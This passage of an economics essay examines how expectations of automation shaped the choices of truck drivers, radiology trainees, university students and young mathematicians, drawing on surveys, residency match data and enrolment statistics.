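Many existing truck drivers reacted differently. Shoag, Strain and Veuger (2021), in *How Do Workers Perceive the Risks from Automation*, surveyed drivers at truck stops in Oklahoma, Louisiana and Texas. About 44 percent were very or somewhat worried about driverless vehicles. But when asked what they would do if they had to leave trucking within a year, only 22 percent mentioned going back to school, while 28 percent said they would save money and 32 percent said they would do nothing to prepare.

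Half the drivers thought a community college course cost more than $600, but the average cost after financial aid is close to zero. Drivers who thought courses were cheap were much more likely to say they would retrain.

The researchers also asked which drivers were seeking further trucking qualifications, such as a permit to carry hazardous cargo. Among the most worried drivers, eight of the 19 who had not given a low price for college were doing so, compared with two of the 17 who had. Shoag and colleagues explain this as a race for the remaining jobs. Suppose two drivers compete for one job worth 3, and a permit costs 1. If neither buys a permit, each has an even chance of the job, worth 1.5. If only one does, he gets the job and ends up with 2, and the other gets nothing. Both therefore buy permits, and each is left with an even chance of the job, worth 0.5 after paying for the permit.

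Knowing the price of college did not make worried drivers plan to leave. Twelve of the 19 and 11 of the 17 expected to still be driving in five years, almost the same proportion. These groups are very small. Interviewers approached 1,237 drivers, of whom 123 answered the main questionnaire and 96 finished it. The analysis also apparently counts some drivers who gave no price among those who thought college expensive.

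Staying in trucking may also have been sensible. Shoag and colleagues estimated what drivers aged 35 and 55 could expect to earn over the rest of their careers. Suppose a driver spends $5,000 on a new qualification and has to take ordinary work if he loses his trucking job. By their estimates, a 55-year-old is better off staying in trucking unless his chance of keeping the job is below about one in three, even if college is free. For a 35-year-old, college becomes the better choice when that chance falls to just under one in two.

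The two studies seem to disagree partly because they cover different people. The drivers surveyed at truck stops were 45 on average and had driven for 16 years, so they had a lot to lose by leaving. Salman's licence data include newcomers, who had no driving career to give up. The truck-stop survey also missed people who had already decided against truck driving.

### How a shortage could speed up automation

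Salman suggests that workers' fear of automation could help bring it about. If fewer people are willing to drive, trucking companies have to pay drivers more, which makes a machine that replaces a driver a better purchase.

Aurora's planned price shows how a driver shortage might lead carriers to switch to self-driving trucks. Aurora plans to let carriers use their own trucks and pay for the self-driving system by the mile, and aims to charge at least 85 cents, according to CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), a Chinese financial report. A carrier whose drivers cost 80 cents a mile in pay and benefits would have no reason to switch. If a shortage raised that cost by 8 percent, about as much as teamsters' relative pay rose before the motor truck arrived, drivers would cost more than 86 cents a mile and the self-driving system would be cheaper.

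Salman measured an earnings difference of only 2.6 percent, which would raise the cost to 82 cents. Other changes matter more. Aurora expects its new equipment to cost less than half as much as the old. Its trucks can also drive the 1,000 miles from Fort Worth to Phoenix without the rest breaks the law requires of human drivers, so a carrier might pay for the system even if it cost more per mile than a driver. High wages could not have brought driverless trucks into regular service in 2018, because nobody had one reliable enough to sell.

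Higher pay also attracts new drivers, which limits the shortage. Many people take up trucking after losing another job, and they may care more about next month's wages than about their job prospects in the 2030s.

Companies that sell automation already use the driver shortage to argue for it. Torc's *Potential Workforce Impacts of Autonomous Trucks* (2025) cites a trucking association's projection that the industry could be short 160,000 drivers by 2030, and presents self-driving trucks as a way to support the workforce without replacing it. If Salman is right, warnings about those trucks may have caused part of the shortage. But Torc also reports that more than 70 percent of drivers leave their employer or the industry each year, which suggests that pay and working conditions are a larger cause. Nobody has measured how much the fear of automation has sped up its adoption in trucking.

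### What investors lost and kept

General Motors bought the self-driving start-up Cruise in 2016 and spent more than $10 billion on it. Cruise began to offer driverless rides in San Francisco soon after Waymo. In October 2023, after a Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian, California suspended the company's permits. General Motors closed the taxi business in December 2024 but kept the technology and many of the engineers for its driver-assistance systems. Cruise's investors were right that driverless taxis would work in San Francisco, since Waymo was running them there, but Waymo gained the customers.

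Aurora survived the delays at its investors' expense. In the second quarter of 2026 it lost $270 million on revenue of $2 million. It spent $225 million in cash on operations and had almost $1.2 billion left, enough for about five more quarters at that rate. The haulage company Hirschbach has signed a preliminary agreement to add 500 Aurora trucks to its fleet in 2027 and 2028. Aurora (2026) says demand is accelerating, but the company will need much more revenue, or more money from investors, before the end of 2027.

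## Radiology after the 2016 advice to stop training radiologists

In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but has not yet looked down (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*).

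American radiologists usually train for five or six years after medical school. Someone who began in 2016 would have qualified at about the time Hinton expected AI to overtake radiologists, and would have had a whole career ahead of them.

By 2026 the United States had about 10 percent more active radiologists than a decade earlier, and hospitals could not hire enough. In 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had been speaking only about image analysis and that he expected radiologists to work with AI. He had given up his prediction about jobs, which was the reason for his advice, while keeping his claim about what AI could do.

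### What medical students told researchers

Bo Gong of the University of British Columbia and colleagues surveyed students at all 17 Canadian medical schools in March 2018. Of the 322 who replied, 70 named radiology as their first choice of specialty. The researchers then asked everyone to rank it again as if AI were not a consideration, and 84 put it first. The difference of 14 students is a sixth of the 84, or about 4 percent of everyone who replied, though Ridley's *Are medical students avoiding radiology because of AI?* describes it as a sixth of respondents giving up radiology because of AI.

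Among the 133 students who had radiology in their top three choices, 29 percent thought AI would replace radiologists in the foreseeable future, but 68 percent thought it would reduce demand for them. Of these students, 56 percent agreed that AI's uncertain impact "makes me worried to choose radiology as my career".

Bin Dahmash, Alabdulkareem and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, asked 476 students in Riyadh the same questions. Radiology was in the top three choices of 125 students, and 139 would have placed it there without AI, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Four of the students who ranked radiology first would have ranked it lower without AI.

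In the United States, Kristin Reeder and Hwan Lee surveyed 463 students at 32 schools between February and April 2020. According to Ridley's *Fear of AI may be scaring medical students from radiology*, 17.7 percent ranked radiology first, and 21.4 percent would have done so without AI. The difference, about 17 students, is again about a sixth of those who would have ranked radiology first without AI.

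Michael Atalay of Brown University's medical school and colleagues asked 532 students about new technologies in general. Murphy's *Concerns about the future of AI are deterring students from pursuing radiology* reports that 23 percent would not consider diagnostic radiology because they thought technology would limit their job prospects. In one class surveyed twice, the share who expected technology to limit job prospects in radiology rose from half in 2017 to 71 percent in 2021. The students were four years older by then, so the increase may partly reflect what they had learned in training.

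A Canadian survey of 401 students and residents (doctors in specialist training), published in 2026, found more mixed opinions. The Brazilian site RT Medical reports that 13 percent ranked radiology first and that only 2.5 percent called AI extremely influential in their choice. Among those interested in radiology, 33 percent said AI discouraged them and 13 percent said it encouraged them. Students who believed AI would reduce the demand for radiologists were half as likely to be interested in the specialty. The belief may have put them off, but students who never liked radiology may also be more willing to believe that it has no future.

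### Applications and training places, 2015 to 2026

Most American medical graduates enter specialist training through a single system, the match, run by the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), so students' actual choices are on record. Every March an algorithm pairs applicants with hospital programmes based on how each side ranked the other. Most radiology places start after a year of general training, some start straight after medical school, and a few are for doctors who have already trained in another field.

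The table counts all three kinds of place in diagnostic radiology. The figures come from NRMP's *Main Match Results and Data 2017* (2017), the association of radiology programme directors (APDR), the radiology news site AuntMinnie (2026), and NRMP's *Results and Data 2026 Main Residency Match* (2026). The totals for 2015 and 2016 are partly calculated from the percentages of places filled.

| Match | Places offered | Places empty after the algorithm ran |
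|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,156 | 151 |
| 2016 | 1,168 | 54 |
| 2017 | 1,090 | 22 |
| 2018 | 1,099 | 10 |
| 2019 | 1,117 | 18 |
| 2020 | 1,146 | 35 |
| 2021 | 1,139 | 17 |
| 2022 | 1,155 | 1 |
| 2023 | 1,176 | 0 |
| 2024 | 1,186 | 4 |
| 2025 | 1,236 | 20 |
| 2026 | 1,268 | 30 |

In 2015, the year before Hinton spoke, radiology had 1,141 applicants for 999 second-year places, its fewest applicants in 15 years, and 55 of 166 programmes had places left over (Shi 2015, *May the Match Be Ever In Your Favor*). The recovery continued after his remark. Applications for the 2018 match were 38.8 percent higher than for the 2015 match, according to HealthExec's *Medical students interested in radiology are worried about AI*. By 2023 there were 2,014 applicants for 1,006 second-year places, and programmes filled every place.

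Hospitals did not follow Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists. They offered 16 percent more training places in 2026 than in 2017. The one clear drop, between 2016 and 2017, came when interventional radiology, in which doctors use scans to guide procedures inside the body, was becoming a separate training route. Hospitals offered 125 interventional places in 2017, up from about a dozen the year before, and many of these had probably been diagnostic places.

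### Why worried students still applied

The surveys mostly reached students who were already interested in radiology. About 22 percent of the students in Gong's survey and 18 percent of those in Reeder and Lee's put radiology first, while nearly 7 percent of all applicants in the 2018 match applied to it. Ridley's *Are U.S. medical students avoiding radiology due to AI?* describes an American survey of over 150 students recruited from radiology interest groups, nearly half of whom were less enthusiastic about radiology because of AI. Interested students are the right people to ask about deterrence, but their answers are of little use for estimating how many students in a whole year group will avoid radiology.

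The researchers also asked students to imagine a world without AI, which is hard to do accurately. In another survey, 18 of the 26 students who had considered radiology had since chosen something else, 11 because of AI and seven for other reasons. According to HealthExec, up to 70 percent of students change direction at this stage of training, so some of the 11 would probably have switched without AI.

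A fixed number of places can hide even a large effect. Suppose 2,400 students would apply for 1,000 places, and fear of AI puts off a sixth of them. The remaining 2,000 still fill every place. Fear then changes who becomes a radiologist and how hard it is to get in, but not how many radiologists hospitals train. American medical students filled 72 percent of second-year radiology places in 2017 and 69 percent in 2026, so the mix has hardly changed since then on this measure. (The figures exclude osteopathic schools, which train doctors under a separate degree.)

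High pay gave students a strong reason to accept the risk. The average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, 9 percent more than the year before. A student who expects AI to shrink the specialty in fifteen years may still earn more there than in a safer specialty. Teamsters' pay rose partly because workers were avoiding the trade, but radiology had more applicants than training places throughout.

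Specialties also gain and lose popularity for reasons that have little to do with AI. Interest in radiology among American students peaked in 2009 and then fell for several years. Emergency medicine had 554 empty places in 2023 and filled 97.9 percent of its places two years later. The students in Atalay's survey thought technology most threatened pathology, radiology and anaesthesiology. In the 2026 match, pathology had two empty places out of 636, and anaesthesiology filled all 2,171 places open to new graduates. Family medicine, which the students did not consider among the most threatened, had 899 empty places out of 5,491, but it also pays much less than radiology.

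### The fall in applicants since 2023

The number of applicants for second-year places fell about 14 percent, from 2,014 in 2023 to 1,741 in 2026. Most of the drop came in the first two years, just after ChatGPT brought AI to wide public attention. If fear of AI ever visibly affected the match, it most likely did so in this period.

In Radiology Business' *Match Day 2025* (2025), Francis Deng, a radiologist at Johns Hopkins University who studies the match, gave two explanations for the drop in applications. He thought AI was one reason, because newer models can interpret images as well as text. The other was competition. He estimated that only 67 percent of radiology applicants got a place in 2023, which gave weaker candidates and those who wanted radiology only as a backup reason to try elsewhere. As fewer people applied and hospitals added places, the success rate rose to 81 percent in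 2025. Deng expected applications to recover once students noticed.

Interventional radiology offers a rough test of whether students were avoiding work they thought AI could do. AI that reads scans threatens it less, because its doctors work with their hands. By APDR's counts, 15.5 percent fewer people applied to diagnostic radiology for the 2026 match than for 2023, while applications to interventional radiology rose from 449 to 512. This fits the idea that students were avoiding AI, but interventional radiology was also a young specialty that was adding places quickly, which attracts applicants. Its 63 extra applicants are also far too few to account for the drop in diagnostic radiology.

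If competition caused the earlier drop in applicants, their number should recover, as Deng expected. If AI caused it, the number should keep falling. In 2026 the number of radiology applicants fell by another 1 percent, while the number of people in the whole match rose by almost 2 percent. Applications had not recovered, but they had not dropped sharply either.

### What AI does in radiology

Hinton's claim about image analysis came true early for some narrow tasks. In 2017 researchers released CheXNet, a model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. According to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, published in 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 700 radiology models for sale, about three quarters of all medical AI devices.

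Most of these models detect one kind of finding in one kind of image, such as lung nodules in chest scans. A radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. About 60 percent of the models concern stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of scans. The models also make errors, and one labeled surgical staples as bleeding. Accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital whose data the developers did not use, because hospitals have different scanners and record cases differently.

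Other programs sort the queue so that urgent scans come first, or draft part of the report. Rad AI's software writes the conclusions section, which the company says saves a radiologist close to an hour a shift. By one estimate, 48 percent of radiologists used any AI in 2024.

Software that does well in tests has not always improved care. In 1998 the FDA approved software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays), and by 2010 doctors were using it for about 74 percent of American mammograms. Trials had shown that it helped, but when researchers followed 43 clinics, the seven that adopted it did 20 percent more biopsies and found no more cancer. In another study, doctors using such software caught barely half of the cancers, while colleagues without it caught 68 percent. The doctors using the software seemed to treat unmarked images as clean. Today's models are far better,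 but a hospital still has to find out how its own doctors will respond to them.

### Law, payment and other work

Regulations limit how far hospitals can replace radiologists, even with an accurate model. The FDA has much looser requirements for a program that assists a doctor than for one that works alone, which must detect and reject any scan it cannot handle. Developers also need new approval when they retrain a model, so the products on sale lag behind the best AI available.

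Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. Malpractice insurers often exclude diagnoses that software makes alone, because a fault in one program could harm many patients at once. A hospital that used software without a doctor could therefore lose its income from the scan and its protection against lawsuits.

In a 2012 study at three hospitals, radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time reading images. They also supervised scans, advised other doctors and taught trainees. A reader of Works in Progress objected that this figure understates the risk from AI, because the total included teaching, hands-on procedures and meals. A typical diagnostic radiologist probably spends a considerably larger share of the working day reading images.

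How much labour AI could save depends on the share of their time radiologists spend reading scans. Suppose reading takes 36 percent of their time, AI halves the reading time per scan, and the other work per scan stays the same. Each scan then takes 82 percent of the time it used to, and the same staff can handle 22 percent more scans. If reading takes 70 percent of their time, they can handle 54 percent more.

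### Why hospitals needed more radiologists

Caseloads grew by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, more than the 22 percent in the first calculation. Americans were getting older, and more of them had health insurance. AI may also have contributed, because tools that make scans quicker and cheaper lead doctors to order more of them. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, in which people use so much more of something when it becomes cheaper that total spending or effort on it rises.

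Radiology had already gone through a similar change when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose 27 percent for ordinary X-rays and 98 percent for CT scans within a year. At hospitals that went digital, the typical wait for an emergency X-ray report fell from more than three days to about a day and a half. Doctors then found new uses for scans. Whole-body CT, once reserved for exceptional injuries, became common, and imaging per insured American rose 60 percent between 2000 and 2008. According to Works in Progress, no radiologist lost a job.

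This pattern depends on people wanting many more scans when the wait or the price falls. Once patients get all the scans that are useful to them, faster reading will reduce the need for radiologists. The rise in caseloads, pay and vacancies suggests that American hospitals had not reached that point by 2026.

### Whether the forecast caused the shortage

In March 2026 American employers were advertising about 4,333 radiologist jobs and took 130 days on average to fill one. Tonie Reincke, an interventional radiologist in Texas, worries that talk of AI replacing radiologists will discourage students and make the shortage worse. Some people blame Hinton's advice for the shortage itself.

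The match data are strong evidence that fear of AI among medical students did not cause the many radiologist vacancies in 2026. Training takes at least five years, so only students who matched by 2021 could have finished by 2026. In the five matches from 2017 to 2021, radiology programmes left 102 places unfilled. Even if fear of AI was the reason for all of them and they stayed unfilled, the loss would equal about 2 percent of the jobs advertised in 2026. The 2015 match alone, before Hinton's remark, left 151 places unfilled.

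Most of the leftover places were later filled. Unmatched applicants can apply for them in the days after the matching algorithm runs. In 2026, 2,971 places across all specialties were still open at that point, and 219 remained at the end of the process. Deng thought that the few radiology programmes with places left in 2025 had probably had no trouble finding qualified candidates.

The number of training places limited the supply of new radiologists more than the number of willing students did. Medicare pays for much of doctors' specialist training, and since 1997 Congress has capped the number of places Medicare funds at most hospitals. A programme also needs enough scans and experienced teachers for its trainees. Deng thinks hospitals have been adding places recently because of the shortage of radiologists and because rising caseloads give them enough work to train more people.

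The forecast could still have done harm that doesn't show up in residency match data. Hospitals increased training places by only about 1.3 percent a year between 2018 and 2024, and some might have expanded faster if their managers had not expected AI to take over the work. Older radiologists might also have retired earlier. Neither effect has been measured, and rising caseloads, burnout and limited training are enough to explain the shortage.

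### How far radiology is a guide to other jobs

People who doubt that AI will cause mass unemployment often cite radiology. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, argues that complex jobs consist of many tasks, and that when AI speeds up people's reading, they spend more time on their other tasks. He compares radiologists with accountants, who moved into advisory work after spreadsheets took over their calculations. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, similarly warns against confusing reading scans with the whole job.

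Others think radiology is a poor guide to AI's effect on other jobs, because radiologists have protections that most workers lack. A company that wants AI to write its advertisements does not need a licensed copywriter to sign them. Its insurer will not refuse to cover the result, and customers pay the same whoever wrote the text. Machines can take over quickly where no such rules apply. They make 94 percent of the decisions about removing content on Facebook and 98 percent on Instagram.

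People disagree about whether radiologists kept their jobs because of the rules or because of their other tasks and the growing demand for scans. If the rules were the reason, radiology's experience offers little reassurance to copywriters or customer-service agents. If the other tasks and growing demand were the reason, the lesson extends to any varied job whose customers want more when the price falls. The evidence so far can't distinguish between these explanations, because most radiology software was too narrow to replace a doctor even where the rules would have allowed it. The effect of the rules would be much easier to see if programs could read any scan reliably.

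## Students' choice of degree since ChatGPT

American radiology programmes kept filling almost all their training places, although many medical students told researchers that AI worried them. Since ChatGPT appeared, students in every subject have had reason to ask whether AI will take the jobs they are preparing for, and many tell pollsters that it has changed their plans. Enrolment in computing has fallen steeply, but students have not clearly moved away from the degrees most exposed to AI.

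### What students told Gallup

In October 2025 the polling company Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, an education charity, surveyed 3,801 American students online. They asked how much, if at all, the students had thought about changing their major or field of study "because of the impact AI might have" (chart in Zhang and Johnson, *AI has students rethinking their majors*). Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* reports that 42 percent of those studying for a bachelor's degree had given it at least a fair amount of thought.

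Sixteen percent of all the students said they had already changed subject because of AI. News reports often give this figure alongside the 42 percent, but among bachelor's students alone it was 13 percent. Among students on associate degrees, which normally take two years, it was 19 percent.

Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* and Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *AI Pushing Students to Consider Changing Majors* give the breakdown by sex and subject:

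| Students | Had thought at least a fair amount about changing | Had changed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 47 percent | 16 percent |
| Men | 60 percent | 21 percent |
| Women | 38 percent | 12 percent |
| Vocational subjects | 71 percent | 26 percent |
| Technology | 70 percent | 25 percent |
| Business | 54 percent | not available |
| Humanities | 54 percent | not available |
| Engineering | 52 percent | not available |
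| Health care | 34 percent | not available |
| Natural sciences | 34 percent | not available |

The table lists students by the subject they were taking when they answered, so the 25 percent in technology had moved into it or between technology subjects. The figure leaves out students who had left technology for another subject. In *A Growing Number of College Students Are Switching Majors*, Shibu (2026) reports that 26 percent of the students who switched went into the social sciences, 17 percent into business and 13 percent into technology. Courtney Brown, a vice president at Lumina, said students were "moving in both directions" on technology, some towards the opportunities and others away from the risk.

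Students often change subject for several reasons at once, and someone who was bored with accounting may also give AI as a reason. Gallup recruited the students from a panel of volunteers, so they may differ from students in general.

*Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), a survey of computing students, found much less influence. Of its high school students, 79 percent said generative AI had made no difference to their decision about studying computing. But a survey on computing education is likely to miss many teenagers whom AI had already put off the subject.

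### What enrolment shows

Enrolment in the degrees most exposed to AI was 8 percent higher in 2025 than in 2017, according to *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI*, an analysis by the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank. Computing enrolment fell 8 percent between 2024 and 2025, but growth in engineering and business, which are also highly exposed, more than offset the decline.

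Across all subjects, those more exposed to AI grew more slowly that year, by about 1.7 percentage points for each additional 0.1 on an exposure scale from 0 to 1. The result just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the think tank treats it as no trend. It could also be weak evidence that some students were avoiding exposed subjects, though a single large subject such as computing might account for most of the result.

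Computing fell further in autumn 2026. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), which uses colleges' own records, gives these changes from a year earlier:

| Level | Computing | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate, four-year colleges | −12.4 percent | +6.2 percent |
| Undergraduate, two-year colleges | −12.3 percent | +4.3 percent |
| Graduate | −10.4 percent | +2.0 percent |

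Total enrolment hardly changed, so students were mostly moving between subjects. Palmer and Knott (2026) point out in *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth* that these figures may change when the final count comes out in January, because only about 46 percent of institutions had reported.

The figures count students in every year of study, so a fall of 12 percent in one year implies a much larger fall in new students. Suppose a department has four classes of 100 and its total drops from 400 to 352. If nobody changes subject midway, the new class has 52 students, a fall of 48 percent. Nationally the fall in new students was probably smaller than that, since some students left computing partway through. At Carleton College in Minnesota, 73 students in the final year were studying computing in October 2026, compared with 34 in the year below, according to MarketWatch (2026).

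### How to measure a degree's exposure

AI exposure describes the tasks in a job, so a degree has no exposure of its own. The Economic Innovation Group works it out from the jobs that graduates take:

degree's exposure = sum over occupations of (share of graduates in the occupation × the occupation's exposure)

The occupation scores come from a widely used study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. They counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes, and gave half weight to tasks that would also need extra software. The shares come from census surveys of graduates aged 22 to 27.

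Suppose half of a degree's graduates become programmers (score 0.8), three in ten become managers (0.5), and the rest work in shops (0.3). The degree's score is the weighted average, 0.4 + 0.15 + 0.06 = 0.61. The think tank calculated this score for 39 groups of degrees and divided them into five bands.

The surveys cover 2009 to 2019 because the pandemic and generative AI may have changed the jobs graduates took after that. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) also uses graduates' jobs from before AI spread. A score built this way misses any later change in where graduates work. The economist Jacob Light instead scores the course descriptions of 1,019 American colleges by how far AI can do what students learn.

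These exposure scores don't show whether a degree is under threat, because employers may respond to AI by hiring fewer graduates or by using each one for more projects. Reading scans was highly exposed in 2016, yet hospitals later had a shortage of radiologists. The most exposed degrees also lead to the highest pay. Frank and colleagues found that exposed jobs had begun to deteriorate before ChatGPT. They also found that, after its release, graduates of highly exposed courses earned more and found work sooner. Light argues that AI could lower or raise the value of such courses, depending on whether it replaces the skills they teach or makes those skills more productive.

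### Why computing fell

Graduate enrolment in computing in the United States fell 14.0 percent in autumn 2025, the steepest drop at any level, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling*. Many graduate students in computing come from abroad, and international graduate enrolment in all subjects fell 5.9 percent that autumn (National Student Clearinghouse, *Fall Undergraduate Enrollment Shows Overall Growth Despite Decline at Private Colleges*, 2026), after the government tightened its rules on foreign students. Unless foreign students avoided computing in particular, a fall of that size would explain less than half of the drop in computing, even if every graduate student in the field had been foreign.

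The National Student Clearinghouse's *Spring 2026 Enrollment Trends* shows that the decline in foreign students continued in the spring, with 4.3 percent fewer in graduate programmes than a year earlier. This decline cannot explain why computing enrolment fell by 12.3 percent at two-year colleges, which enrol few foreign students. New limits on loans to graduate students, which took effect in 2026, cannot explain the undergraduate decline either.

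Some students moved to related subjects. Data science and data analytics, which the federal classification of degrees added in 2020, had nearly 80,000 students by autumn 2025 (the National Student Clearinghouse's *Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education*). A student who chooses data science over computer science lowers the computing figure but is still studying a subject closely related to AI.

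Computing had also grown very fast. At the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, undergraduate enrollment in computer science rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell to 555 in 2025, still almost twice the 2015 figure. Many students had chosen computing because they expected it to guarantee a well-paid job, and they had the least reason to stay when those jobs became harder to get. Excessive growth makes a later fall likely, but does not explain why the fall began when it did.

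The weak job market for young programmers helps explain the timing. *College students are changing course in search of 'AI-proof' majors* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that Ben Aybar, who graduated in computer science from the University of Chicago in 2025, applied for about 50 jobs without getting an interview. Earlier research on engineers and biomedical scientists found that students respond to current conditions in their field. Younger students hear about cases like Aybar's from friends and can draw conclusions about the field without a view on how AI will affect it.

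Students may also expect AI to do the work they are training for by the time they graduate. Josephine Timperman, a student at Miami University in Ohio, switched from business analytics to marketing because she thought AI could easily automate the statistics and coding she was learning. In the Gallup poll, seven in ten technology students had also considered changing subject.

Engineering and business grew in 2025, and data science attracted more students. These subjects are also highly exposed to AI, which counts against fear of automation as the main cause of the fall in computing. A weak job market after a decade of rapid growth could account for most of the fall, with fear of automation adding to it. The two causes are hard to separate because some employers stopped hiring beginners in anticipation of AI. A student who avoids computing for lack of vacancies may be reacting to those employers'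 forecasts, even if she has made none herself.

### Choosing in 2026 for a job in 2030

A student who starts a four-year degree in 2026 will look for work in 2030, when pay may be very different from what people with that degree earn now.

Suppose computing jobs pay $80,000 a year and nursing jobs $70,000. The student thinks that AI may cut pay in computing to $50,000 by 2030 and puts the chance at p. She expects a computing degree to lead to a salary of

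80,000 − 30,000p

which is below $70,000 if p is more than one in three. Today's wages are the same whether p is 5 percent or 50 percent, so they cannot settle her choice. A programmer deciding whether to take a one-year contract in 2026 can ignore p almost entirely.

Even a correct forecast for 2030 covers only the start of a student's career. If she discounts future pay at 5 percent a year and works for 40 years at a constant salary, the first five years account for a quarter of the present value of her pay. Christina Paxson, the president of Brown University, told a meeting of university leaders in 2026 that they needed to consider what students would need in 10, 20 or 30 years, and that "none of us know".

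The job market when students choose a degree can be a poor guide to the one they will graduate into. Students who chose computing in 2021, when technology firms were recruiting heavily, graduated into a slump in 2025. Students who avoid computing because of that slump could graduate to find a shortage of computing graduates. As with the teamsters, employers might have to pay more to attract people to a threatened occupation. A student who thinks others are overreacting therefore has a reason to choose computing.

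How much a wrong forecast hurts a student also depends on what else the degree is good for. In *Field Choice, Skill Specificity, and Labor Market Disruptions*, Smeets, Tian and Traiberman model students who choose a field with the future in mind and later choose an occupation. Switching occupation later is easier from some fields than from others. A student who has no idea which jobs AI will take can still prefer a degree that leads to many kinds of work.

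### What students think a degree leads to

Many students misjudge which jobs a degree leads to. Conlon and Patel (2023), in *What Jobs Come to Mind?*, found that American first-year students greatly exaggerate the chance of getting a subject's best-known job. The blog Conversable Economist quotes figures from the version published in 2026, for which the economists asked undecided students at Ohio State University to estimate how many graduates worked in various careers:

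| Degree | Job | Students' average estimate | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | Artist | 53 percent | 17 percent |
| Journalism | Journalist | 47 percent | 4 percent |
| Psychology | Counsellor | 43 percent | 21 percent |
| Political science | Lawyer | 38 percent | 16 percent |

These beliefs distort how students respond to news about AI. If AI replaced every journalist, a student with the average belief would think that nearly half of journalism graduates had been replaced. The actual share would be 4 percent, and the prospects of the rest would depend on how AI affected their jobs. The mistake can also make a degree look safer than it is. Someone who trusts that AI will never replace counsellors may choose psychology without considering the 79 percent of its graduates who do other jobs.

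The Economic Innovation Group found that the vast majority of young computing graduates work in computer and mathematical occupations, and that this share fell by less than a percentage point between the years before the pandemic and 2023 to 2024. News about programming jobs is therefore a better guide to the prospects of computing graduates than news about newspapers is to those of journalism graduates.

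Conlon and Patel also gave some of the students the true figures. Those students changed their intended subject more often and stayed undecided for longer. Their choice of courses also seemed to shift, though that estimate is less precise. Information about jobs can therefore change students' plans, which is a reason to test information about AI in the same way.

### Experiments that tell students about AI

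Economists have registered at least four experiments of this kind, but the registry lists no results for any of them.

The oldest study is *AI and Labour Market Expectations*, for which Yang, Zhu and Zhu (2023) planned to recruit 2,160 vocational college students. One group watched a video unrelated to AI, another watched a neutral account of how language models had developed, and a third watched the same account with examples of their use at work. The economists then asked the students how likely they were to choose a career that relies heavily on AI. They finished collecting data in June 2024, but their registry entry still listed no paper when they updated it in December 2025.

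Huang, Mao and Shi (2026), in *AI Information and High School Students' College Major Choices*, planned a trial with about 1,500 students at two Chinese high schools in June and July 2026. Half the classes would read about AI's possible effects on jobs, and half would read general advice on choosing a subject. Because the economists assign whole classes, the trial has only 40 independent units, and ordinary differences between classes could hide a moderate effect.

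In *Adapting to AI*, Chuan et al. (2026) plan to show half of 3,000 Michigan State University undergraduates an interactive ranking of occupations by AI exposure and let them question a chatbot about it. The other half will see the same occupations grouped by first letter and use a chatbot that gives ordinary career advice. The economists will then follow the students' courses, degrees and jobs until 2036.

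The study may still miss important effects. With 1,500 students in each group, it has a good chance, by a standard calculation, of detecting a fall in a subject's share of students from 10 percent to 7 percent. A fall from 10 to 8.8 percent, proportionally as large as the 2026 decline in computing, would probably look like chance.

The Danish experiment in *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Career Choice* (Cullen et al., 2026) is the only one designed to separate exposure from threat. The economists planned to invite more than 100,000 people who had recently left school or were about to. Each participant names two fields, such as gardening and economics, and half of them learn what share of the tasks in each field AI can do by itself. Separately, half the participants read that exposure to AI may lead to better job opportunities, and the other half read that it may worsen them.

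If students treat exposure as a threat only after reading the pessimistic account, the interpretation matters more than the score. Every student reads one of the two accounts, so the experiment cannot show how students would respond to the figures alone. The economists hope to link the answers to official application and enrolment records to see whether changed intentions lead to different choices. The trial runs until the end of December 2026.

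### Young mathematicians in the autumn of 2026

By 2026, mathematicians had seen AI's mathematical ability for themselves. In May of that year, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős. In August, OpenAI announced ten further advances in mathematics and computer science. An AI-generated solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids and gases, followed in September.

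Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers between 17 September and 8 October for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. They asked whether "the probability of you continuing in academic math" had gone up or down in the last couple of months, and 69.9 percent said it had gone down. Almost all answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released solutions to hundreds more problems.

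The survey did not collect hiring figures, but universities had had little time to change their hiring. Most American mathematics departments advertise in the autumn for posts that start the following year, so few had filled any since the summer's results. The respondents were therefore mostly reacting to what they expected universities to do. One imagined an administrator choosing between $2,000 of AI use and a researcher on $40,000 a year. Another worried less about getting a permanent post than about what use they would be in it after five or ten years. Others thought universities might need more mathematicians to keep up with AI.

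AI's current effect on the work can be a reason to leave, as can expected job losses. Most respondents already used AI in their research, and some disliked how it was changing their work. One would rather leave than do mathematics mainly by directing AI, despite being able to compete that way.

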